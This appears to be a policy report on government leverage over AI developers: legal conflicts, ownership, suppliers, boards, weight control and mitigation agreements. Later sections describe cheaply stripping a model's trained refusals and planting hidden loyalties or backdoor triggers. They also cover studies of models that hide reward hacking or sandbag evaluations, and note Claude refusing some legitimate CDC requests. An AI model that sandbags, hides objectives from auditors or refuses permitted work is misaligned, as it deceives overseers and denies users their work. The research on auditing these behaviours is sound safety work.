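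Some of the pressure came from a third government, the United States. Dutch court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to escape US export restrictions on Wingtech. An assessor who looked only at the Netherlands and China would have missed this.

The Dutch government could take over Nexperia's decisions in a single day, but it couldn't enforce them at the company's factory in Dongguan. An AI developer with a full copy of its weights abroad might fare worse. Nexperia's Chinese plant still needed wafers from Europe, whereas a breakaway subsidiary with the weights and enough computing power could keep serving the model without headquarters, missing only later versions.

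### When two governments' orders conflict

The dispute over Nexperia has since moved into Dutch and Chinese courts. Zhang's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others for carrying out what it calls discriminatory Dutch measures. A Chinese court has frozen about 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). On 11 November 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech responded that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*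 (2026). Nexperia could owe damages in China for obeying Dutch orders that it could not lawfully ignore in the Netherlands.

Some laws are designed to make conflicts between different countries' legal demands more likely. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets those harmed sue. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data can be recognised or enforced only if it rests on an international agreement, though the regulation allows some transfers on other grounds. A company can cite such a law when it asks a foreign judge for leniency, but the judge doesn't have to agree. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign law against disclosure doesn't take away an American court's power to order it, and American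 judges weigh the competing interests case by case.

Governments sometimes settle these conflicts in advance. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that let each side's investigators send some data demands directly to the other's companies. Under the CLOUD Act, a provider can also ask an American judge to cancel a demand for a foreign customer's data if complying would break the law of a country with such an agreement. These arrangements cover evidence about customers, and nothing comparable exists for model weights or changes to a model.

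Without an agreement, a developer will usually obey the government that can punish it sooner and more severely. If the European Commission asked to evaluate an American model under Article 92 while an order like the one of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from using it, the developer would almost certainly refuse the Commission. Refusing could lead to a fine after months of procedure, whereas defying the Commerce Department could send executives to prison. The developer might well persuade the Commission to excuse the refusal.

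Orders conflict only when one government requires what another forbids. If the United States bars foreigners from using a model and the EU orders its recall, the developer can comply with both by switching it off. Operating in many countries therefore makes a service easier to disable, since each government can add its own prohibition. Operating in many countries may also make the weights somewhat harder to extract, because a second government can forbid the transfer, but only if it finds out in time and has leverage over the developer.

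## Ownership, boards and dependence on suppliers

A government can often get what it wants from a developer without issuing an order, by pressuring someone the developer depends on. An official might speak informally to an investor, a cloud company or the office that grants visas. To find where such pressure could be applied, an assessor lists everyone the developer would struggle to replace and works out which governments have power over each of them. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is unusually useful for this because a company that sells shares to the public must disclose its large owners, debts and main contracts.

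### Large and foreign shareholders

The threshold for a foreign shareholder on Standard Form 328 is 5 per cent of any class of shares. OpenAI is over this threshold because the Japanese technology investor SoftBank held about 11 per cent of the company at the end of 2025. Microsoft and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, both American, each held about a quarter. Two of Anthropic's largest outside shareholders are also American. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 per cent and Google's at 13.4 per cent after the company's stock market listing in November.

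Gulf state funds have invested in several labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, bought shares in OpenAI in 2024 and was among the lead investors in Anthropic's funding round of February 2026. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and in Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The sizes of these stakes are mostly private, but an assessor can sometimes work out an upper limit. The February round raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, so all its investors together bought less than 8 per cent of Anthropic, and MGX was one of many. MGX's stake in Anthropic is therefore best recorded as "unknown, probably below 5 per cent".

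A fund with 2 per cent of the shares can't elect a director, but a developer that hopes for more investment from the fund has a reason to listen to it. Dario Amodei made this point in an internal memo that Wired obtained in July 2025. He expected the implied promise of future investment to give Gulf states some soft power over Anthropic. He thought the company should take the money anyway and refuse if those states asked for more than a financial stake.

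The 5 per cent threshold also works badly for a company of this size. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at its listing price, so a state fund could have held shares worth almost $70 billion and stayed under the threshold. An assessor should therefore also record what the holding is worth, whether the lab expects more money from the same source, and what else the investor's government provides. For example, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs both MGX and G42, the company building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and others. The form would cover the shares and the data centre in separate questions, although the same official has influence over both.

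### Amazon's several roles

Amazon's influence over Anthropic comes from contracts rather than shareholder votes. It holds Class N stock, which carries the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one.

According to Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon through April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power, and can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach. Amazon will invest up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Amazon also held $6.2 billion of older loans, which it could recover by withholding money it owed Anthropic under other agreements. Some of Amazon's notes became shares at the listing, which increased its stake and reduced its leverage as a creditor.

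Amazon was also the source of the report that led to the June order. It had a lot to lose from a shutdown, so there is no need to suspect that it wanted one. The episode shows that a company this close to a developer can learn about weaknesses that the government would otherwise have missed. An assessor should ask which suppliers and investors test the developer's models and whether they have agreed to tell the developer about problems before they tell officials. Such an agreement would give the developer time to fix a problem, but it might also delay a warning that the government ought to receive.

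A government can put pressure on an AI developer through its suppliers, even if they aren't hostile to the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's February directive to military contractors covered them. If they had taken it literally and dropped Anthropic, Claude would have lost most of the computers it ran on, without any order to Anthropic. They kept serving Claude to customers outside defence, and Judge Lin suspended the directive within a month. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. The February directive is better evidence that an official might try to make suppliers do so.

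### Measuring dependence

The simplest measure of dependence on suppliers is the largest supplier's share of committed spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and about $45 billion to Microsoft. Google's share of the total is 44 per cent. Anthropic can run Claude on chips designed by Google, Amazon or Nvidia, so losing one cloud company would hurt it badly but probably wouldn't stop the service.

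A better measure combines the supplier's share with the notice it must give and the time needed to replace it. By this measure, Anthropic's most worrying supplier is SpaceXAI, the AI division of Musk's SpaceX. According to Zinner, Anthropic expected to be paying SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all its capacity arrived in December 2026. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, spread evenly from mid-2026, total only about $2.9 billion a month, although actual spending may be higher. Either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could lose much of SpaceXAI's capacity by that summer.

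A large data centre usually takes more than a year to build. SpaceX competes with Anthropic, so it has its own reasons to cancel. It also depends heavily on NASA and the Pentagon for business, so the government could press it to cancel. There is no sign that anyone in government has done so. Still, the 90 days matter more to this assessment than the contract's full value of $120.5 billion.

Buying from several chip designers gives an AI developer only limited protection, because TSMC makes nearly all their advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. A TSMC subsidiary was one of seven companies that bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing, and a Taiwanese government fund owns about 6 per cent of TSMC. Neither stake gives Taiwan's government much control over Anthropic. The government could put far more pressure on the company by restricting chip exports.

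The table gives one measure for each kind of dependence.

| Dependence | Measure | Anthropic in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Largest supplier's share of minimum spending | Google, 44 per cent of the total for three companies |
| Suppliers that can leave | Monthly spending at risk, and notice | SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion; 90 days from early 2027 |
| Chip manufacturing | Share of chips from one manufacturer | TSMC, probably nearly all |
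| Government revenue | Share of revenue, and the loss if that government turned hostile | Pentagon, under 1 per cent; several billion dollars, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Foreign staff | Share of the people needed to run and update models who hold visas | Unknown |
| Permits | Share of next year's capacity that still needs a permit or licence | Unknown |
| New money | Months of committed payments that cash would cover | About 40 at the current rate, fewer as payments rise |

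The figure for government revenue compares the Pentagon agreement, worth at most $200 million, with about $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Officials have discretion over staff visas that is hard to challenge. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad and let the homeland security secretary exempt a whole company in the national interest. An official with that power can reward or punish a lab by granting or refusing an exemption, without mentioning the lab's models. The assessor should ask for a list of the few dozen people the lab couldn't ship an update without, and count how many of them are on visas.

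Local governments can also put pressure on a developer through permits. Musk's data centre in Memphis, for instance, needed an air-quality permit from the county health department for its gas turbines. For data centres abroad, the US government can hold up export licences for the chips. A delay alone is enough to hurt a lab that has already sold the capacity to its customers.

A planned share sale makes a company temporarily but seriously more vulnerable to government pressure. During the June shutdown, Semafor observed that it is hard to take a company public at nearly $1 trillion while one of its key products is off the market. Anthropic's staff hurried to Washington that week to negotiate. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, decides when a company's registration takes effect, so officials could also delay a sale that way. The agency doesn't seem to have done this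 to Anthropic, whose shares began trading less than four weeks after it published its prospectus.

The sale closed on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) had put its existing cash at $131 billion. About $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the year from 30 September, so for now Anthropic has little need to please any particular investor. But its commitments total about $900 billion over a longer period, and to pay for them it will depend on customers and probably on lenders, both of whom the government can frighten. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Nolan lists possible nationalisation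 among the political risks in the filing.

Anthropic published the contracts behind this prospectus but blacked out the revenue targets that govern Google's funding and the capacity milestones that govern Amazon's (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Outsiders therefore can't tell how close Anthropic is to missing a target or milestone, or how much discretion the investor would then have. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of rent for equipment. The interest rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", so a dispute could quickly become expensive.

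Some suppliers are missing from the prospectus. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared an amended version of the prospectus with filings by Anthropic's partners and counted 18 relationships. Only four were named in both the prospectus and the partners' filings. The prospectus did not name the cloud company Akamai, to which Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion. An assessor should search the suppliers' filings as well as the developer's.

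### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no shares in Anthropic, elects four directors. The trustees select their own successors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which is enough to choose the other three directors.

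Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days. Until then, ordinary shareholders can't remove the management, however much money a government costs them. This protects against pressure through the share price, which is one of the easier kinds for officials to apply.

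The trust is a weaker check on the founders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust's 2023 design, in which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the founders wanted to give in to a government, the trustees could therefore resist only until the employees sided with the founders. Before that, the trust could still replace most of the board, which could then dismiss the chief executive.

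Vacant seats also affect who controls a board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October. Its appointees therefore had half the votes on a six-member board, and the chief executive could break a tie. An assessor should count only the directors in office, because a vacant seat is unlikely to be filled during a crisis that lasts a weekend.

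It is less clear whether the trustees can veto a particular decision, such as releasing a model or accepting a Pentagon contract. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said he had not seen any explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on releases. The trust's best-documented power is replacing directors, which takes time.

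### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has more direct formal power. It can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, although it owns only 26 per cent of the shares. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own standards. Normally the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to intervene to block a release they have approved.

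| Body | Power over directors | Power over models | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven | Mostly through directors | Founders and employees together can overrule it |
| Anthropic's founders | Elect three of seven | Through directors and management | Share lapses if fewer than three remain |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes all | Through directors and its committee | Many people sit on both boards |
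| OpenAI's safety committee | None | Can halt a release | Has to overrule the chief executive |

People who sit on both the OpenAI foundation's board and the company's may hesitate to use the foundation's powers against a company they help to run. OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and became a non-voting observer on the company's.

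The foundation also gives governments leverage that Anthropic's trust does not. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it set out the committee's powers in an agreement with California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state. The attorney general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement. That helps the public hold OpenAI to its promises, but it also lets a state official put pressure on the foundation. An assessor should give California its own row in the table for OpenAI.

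A board can have the legal power to make a decision and still be unable to sustain it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him four days later, after employees revolted and investors objected. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. That dispute wasn't with a government, but a board that defied Washington would also need the support of its staff, investors and cloud suppliers, and the government can make promises or threats to all of them.

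### Could a board refuse a government?

A board can be a useful defence when a government makes a threat without a legal order. Hegseth's February ultimatum was a demand to sign a contract, which directors may lawfully refuse. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as shareholders' financial interests, which makes it easier to defend a refusal that could cost billions. But if the government is threatening to cripple the company, a director who wants to give in can cite the same duty.

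Neither a trust nor a charitable foundation can permit a company's directors to disobey a valid government order while it stands. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, and a Delaware judge wrote in a 2011 case about a coal company that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors who knowingly approve a violation can face lawsuits from shareholders, and under export law they could face prison. Directors may still challenge the order in court, ask a judge to suspend it, or choose the narrowest way of complying.

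The June order also left a board only a few hours to act. Directors can help in such a case only if they have planned for it, for example by deciding who may cut off a model and when to go to court.

Secrecy can keep directors and trustees from learning about a government demand. The recipient of a national security letter is usually allowed to tell only its lawyers and the people it needs in order to comply, who may not include a trustee. If a demand is classified, directors without a clearance can't see it. Directors or trustees who are supposed to stop a bad decision might therefore not learn about it until years later.

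Governments may also be able to put pressure on the people on these bodies. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined Anthropic's trust in October, sits on JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs a national security think tank in Washington. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, is on the board's safety and risk committee. Such people may know whom to call when an order arrives, and may get it softened, but they may also have more to lose by fighting it. An assessor should extend the question about managers who advise a government to trustees.

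Anthropic's structure has another possible weakness, though it is untested. The trust elects a majority of the board through one Class T share. If Congress authorised the seizure of that share, the government could argue that it owed very little compensation because the share has no claim on profits. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the share passing to someone not bound by its mission, and that directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. Those provisions might slow a hostile owner down, but the directors it elected would interpret them.

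Little public evidence shows what these bodies did in the disputes of 2026. Amodei conducted the February talks and announced the refusal himself. Neither the trust nor the board removed him afterwards, although Anthropic estimated that the dispute could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. This suggests that they at least tolerated his decision. The trust's visible acts were appointments. Anthropic (2026) announced on 9 July that the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke had joined, and Stubbs followed in October. Neither appointment shows what the trustees thought of the June order. OpenAI's foundation has also given no public sign of a role in the company's response to the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

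Private support from Anthropic's governing bodies would probably leave no public trace, so an assessor should record their conduct in 2026 as "unknown" and ask for the minutes. The most useful minutes would be from 24 to 26 February, when Anthropic had two days to decide whether to refuse and its directors had time to meet.

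## Whether the developer could carry out the demand

A government that wins in court and persuades the board will still get nothing if nobody at the company can do what it asks. Somebody has to stop the servers, copy the files or retrain the model. An assessor should find out who those people are, what permissions they have and how long they would take.

### Switching a model off

How easily a developer can disable a model depends mostly on whose computers run it.

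| Where the model runs | Who can switch it off | What survives an order to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | A few of the developer's engineers | Only models the order leaves out |
| Cloud company's service | The cloud company, at the developer's request or a government's | Anything the cloud company keeps running |
| Customer's isolated network | The customer, or the contractor that runs it | The installed version |
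| Published weights | Each holder of a copy, separately | Every copy already downloaded |

A developer can also cut off a single customer on its own service. jhallard mentions that staff at the rival lab xAI were using Claude through a coding tool until Anthropic stopped them. A government could ask a developer to cut off one foreign ministry or newspaper in the same way, and other customers would not notice.

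When a developer offers a model through a cloud company, that company can also cut off access to it. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for offering other companies' models, Amazon copies each model into accounts that the developer cannot enter. Anthropic would therefore need Amazon's help to withdraw Claude from Bedrock, and a government could go to Amazon without telling Anthropic. The need for a cloud company's help gives little protection against the US government, because the three big cloud companies are all American.

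A developer has no connection to a model on an isolated network, so it can't disable the model unless it built in a time limit or a licence that needs renewing. An assessor should ask about both mechanisms. Even the customer may find such a model hard to remove. The Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its systems in early March, and at a hearing on 30 July its lawyer expected the removal to finish on 30 September, according to Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

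The June order cut off every user because Anthropic couldn't tell which of them were foreign. Asking account holders for passports would have solved only part of the problem, because many of Anthropic's customers are companies that build Claude into their own products, and the person typing may be two or three contracts away from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even a check that was wrong about only 1 per cent of 100 million users would misclassify a million of them, and each foreigner it let through could be a violation.

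The order also covered the company's foreign employees, so even a perfect check on customers would not have been enough to comply. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would also have needed enough American engineers to run both models without their foreign colleagues. A developer that wants to keep part of its service running under a similar order has to prepare for both problems in advance.

### Who can copy the weights

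Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people must authorise any access to its model weights, and that it limits how fast data can leave its network. Because the weights are so large, the speed limit would give someone watching the network time to notice them being copied out. A terabyte, roughly the size of a top open model, takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed.

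Under a valid order, the two people who must approve a copy can approve it, and a third can carry it out of the building on a drive. The number of approvals required still affects secrecy, since a handover that needs two engineers is much easier to hide than one that needs twenty.

A developer could require approval from staff in several countries before anyone copies a model's weights, so that no single government had power over all the approvers. This helps a little, but executives can usually rewrite an internal rule. The computers that answer customers' requests also need the weights in usable form, so whoever controls those computers may be able to copy the weights without approval. If the model runs in a cloud company's data centre, that includes the cloud company.

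### What a seized copy is worth

To run the model, a government that obtained the weights would also need suitable chips, software that spreads the model across them, and people who can keep the system working. A government with a good cloud contractor could probably manage this in weeks, and faster if the developer's staff helped.

Improving the model is much harder. jhallard calls a seized model a "depreciating asset" because within a quarter it would no longer match the best closed models, and within a year it might be behind what a skilled hobbyist could run at home. He says the labs have no written recipe and depend on a few researchers' judgement about which experiments to trust, and on teams that work well together for reasons nobody fully understands. His best evidence is Meta, which hired leading researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and still hadn't caught up when he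 wrote in early 2026.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues nearly the opposite, that a government with the weights can use the model as it chooses because no supplier can withdraw it. But the paper is about open-weight models, whose users share serving software and fixes, and whose developers often publish successors. A government that seized a closed model would have to write the software, fix problems and develop any successors itself.

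How much a copy's ageing matters depends on what it is used for. An agency that wants to search an enemy's software for flaws could do a great deal in three months. In July the British and American evaluators whose work Woodward and Rogoyski describe tested models on 41 recent flaws in a browser component. The best closed models averaged 20 successes at the most severe kind of attack, taking control of the program. Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model, had none. A copy of one of those closed models would have been valuable that summer even if nobody improved it. But one copy is a poor substitute for a willing supplier if a military wants to build AI into its systems for a decade.

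A government that seized a copy of a model could also remove most of its trained refusals with little help from the developer. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with one graphics chip and less than $200. The altered model refused only about 1 per cent of requests in two sets of harmful prompts, and it kept its general abilities. Today's largest models would cost more to alter, but the method doesn't depend on knowing how the developer trained the original. An assessor who finds that a government could obtain the weights should assume that it could also weaken the model's refusals.

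### Changing terms, filters or training

| Change | Who has to act | Likely time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Executives and lawyers | Hours, once they agree | Trust of staff and customers |
| Standing instructions or filters | One or a few engineers | Minutes to remove; weeks to build and test a new filter | Mistakes in ordinary use |
| Trained behaviour | Specialists in training and testing | Days to weeks, perhaps longer | Side effects, delays and departures |

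The times are rough estimates and assume that the staff cooperate.

A change of terms would have taken effect at once for the Pentagon, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the existing ones. The August ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the usage policy as a purely contractual limit. The military version of Claude had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. Once the new terms were signed, the only remaining obstacle to the two disputed uses would have been Claude's own refusals.

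A developer also gives its model standing instructions, which the service adds to each conversation and which are even easier to change than a filter. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and admitted that someone had bypassed its review process. If one employee can make such a change without permission, the developer can make one when a government demands it.

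jhallard expects retraining to meet the most resistance. In his scenario, the lab argues that nobody understands how a model's refusals relate to its intelligence, so the government can't specify what it wants. *Emergent Misalignment* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this argument. After OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave harmful answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time. A rushed order to remove one kind of refusal could damage behaviour that the government wanted to keep.

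Making a model that refuses less is ordinary work for Anthropic, which already trains special versions of Claude for national security customers. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than one of these versions, found that Claude refused some of its legitimate requests. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The main obstacle to forced retraining is probably that the few people who do it well might leave, or might work less carefully if they stayed.

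### Could Anthropic reach the Pentagon's copies?

When Emil Michael warned about interference in the middle of an operation, he assumed that Anthropic could reach copies of Claude it had already delivered. In the same March memo, he wrote about hidden "backdoors" and "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic answered with a sworn statement from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He said that once the company delivers a model to the Pentagon or its contractor, it can't access the model, see prompts, alter the model or shut it down. An installed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a complete replacement, which the cloud company and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company summarized its position in April by saying it had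 no "kill switch".

The government produced no evidence to rebut this, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later his second declaration discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers feared that Anthropic might poison a future model, and said real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

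At the July hearing, the government's lawyer said the military can take a rifle apart to check it but can't do the same with a model, so each new version might contain an undisclosed guardrail. Judge Lin asked how this differed from a shipment of drones with a hidden fault. Anthropic's lawyer added that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept quiet.

Lin treated the lack of access as undisputed. She thought the remaining danger applied to many suppliers of military software, and that the government had given no good reason to think Anthropic would exploit it. She also noted that nothing in the record showed why the Pentagon's own tests would miss a hidden bias.

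The appeals court majority in Washington didn't find a kill switch either, but thought its absence didn't matter. The judges wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). They also relied on restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that these had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

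The two courts agree more on the facts than their rulings suggest. Neither found that Anthropic could access an installed copy, and nobody denies that it shapes the next version. Lin was right that this is true of every AI developer, and the majority was right that it is a real form of control. The same applies to an allied government running Claude on an isolated network. Washington couldn't make Anthropic switch off that copy, but it could make Anthropic withhold the next version, or perhaps change it.

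### Would outsiders notice a secret change?

Users noticed within hours that Grok had started bringing up the same topic repeatedly, because it did so even in answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about baseball. A competent government would ask for a less conspicuous change. Outsiders have three main ways to look for such a change.

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build an altered file with the original's fingerprint. If a developer publishes the fingerprint of each version, a customer with its own copy can check in minutes that it has the same file as everyone else. The list of fingerprints has to be public and permanent, or the developer could give one customer a false entry.

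A customer of a hosted service never has the weights file, so it must trust the developer's word or rely on special chips that measure what they load and sign the result. A fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover filters or standing instructions. A mismatch shows only that two files differ, as they would after any legitimate update. If a government had the model altered before the developer published the fingerprint, the altered model would pass the check.

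A customer can test for changes in a model by sending it the same questions every week and comparing the answers. Because models vary their wording at random, the comparison has to be statistical. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published, and 11 of the services gave detectably different answers. With about ten samples per question, the test detected a typical alteration 77 per cent of the time.

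That result is encouraging for open-weight models, where anyone can run the original for comparison. With a closed model, the customer can compare only with earlier answers, and a difference may just be an improvement. Rare changes are even harder to detect. If an alteration affects one request in 10,000, a tester who sends 1,000 random requests has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and would need to send roughly 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, the tester might not recognise it. If the developer serves the altered model to only one customer, tests by anyone else will not detect the change.

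Some alterations are easy to find because the tester knows what to ask. If a government had Claude's refusal to help with mass surveillance removed for all users, a journalist could discover the change in an afternoon. A new loyalty that appears only in certain conversations would be much harder to find.

An auditor can examine a model's internals as well as question it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the hidden aim without knowing what it was. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, did not.

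A later, less comforting result came from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025 by Jordan Taylor and colleagues working with Britain's AI Security Institute. One team trained some models to deliberately do badly on certain tests. Another team couldn't reliably tell these models from honest ones, even though it could examine the models' internals. Further training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which caused false alarms.

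In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, that the models don't admit to when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that generated many varied questions. Tools that had worked well alone often helped it less than expected. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and how thoroughly they had trained the model to deny it. A government's engineers could choose the methods that are hardest to detect.

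Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) had more success with a narrower problem. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner for models that behave normally until a particular phrase appears in their input. Such models tend to memorise the examples used to train this behaviour, so the scanner can often extract the phrase from them. However, it needs the model's files and works best when the phrase always produces much the same response.

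These experiments all use behaviours that researchers planted, mostly in models smaller than the best commercial ones, so they give only a rough idea of how well an audit would detect behaviour planted under a real order. They do suggest, in answer to Lin's question about the Pentagon's tests, that comparing a model's answers with a baseline is a reasonable way to find ordinary faults but can easily miss something a skilled team has hidden. The Pentagon could at least ask for deeper access as a condition of buying, but most customers don't have the bargaining power to do so.

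An audit also covers only the version the auditor saw, so customers need a fingerprint to check that they are using the same one. The auditor's location matters too, because an American auditor could receive the same secrecy order as the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, is harder for Washington to silence, but an order like the one in June would bar its foreign staff from using the model.

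## Proxy boards and other agreements for foreign-owned defence contractors

A foreign company can own every share of an American defence contractor and still have almost no say in running it. The US government often requires this before it gives such a contractor access to its most sensitive secrets, and sets the terms in a mitigation agreement. An AI developer with foreign owners might sign one to win classified work, or adopt similar restrictions to reassure customers. These agreements make it harder for the owner's government to direct the company, but they offer no protection from the US government, which approves and enforces them.

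### The five instruments

A company under foreign ownership, control or influence can't get a security clearance until it has dealt with the problem. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors' security for the Pentagon, has five main instruments for this. The choice depends mostly on the size of the foreign stake and whether it comes with seats on the board.

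| Instrument | Ownership it suits | Who sits on the board | What the owner may decide | Classified information allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Minority stake with no right to a seat | The company's usual directors | Only what its shares let it vote on | No special limit |
| Security control agreement | Minority stake with a right to a seat | Owner's representative and at least one outside director | Has a voice, but no control | No special limit |
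| Special security agreement | Majority or controlling stake | One or two owner's representatives, one or two cleared officers, three outside directors | Has a voice in the business, but no board majority | Up to Secret; anything more sensitive may need special approval |
| Proxy agreement | Majority or controlling stake | Three proxy holders and any directors they elect | Can withhold consent to a few major decisions, such as a merger | No special limit |
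| Voting trust | Majority or controlling stake | Three trustees and any directors they elect | The same as under a proxy agreement | No special limit |

A board resolution is little more than a formal promise. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British investor who owns 10 per cent of a contractor but can't appoint a director. The contractor's board names the investor, records the shares, and certifies every year that it can keep the investor away from classified information. If a Danish company owned 25 per cent and could appoint a director, the contractor would need a security control agreement and would have to add an outside director, a cleared US citizen with no ties to the contractor or the Danish company.

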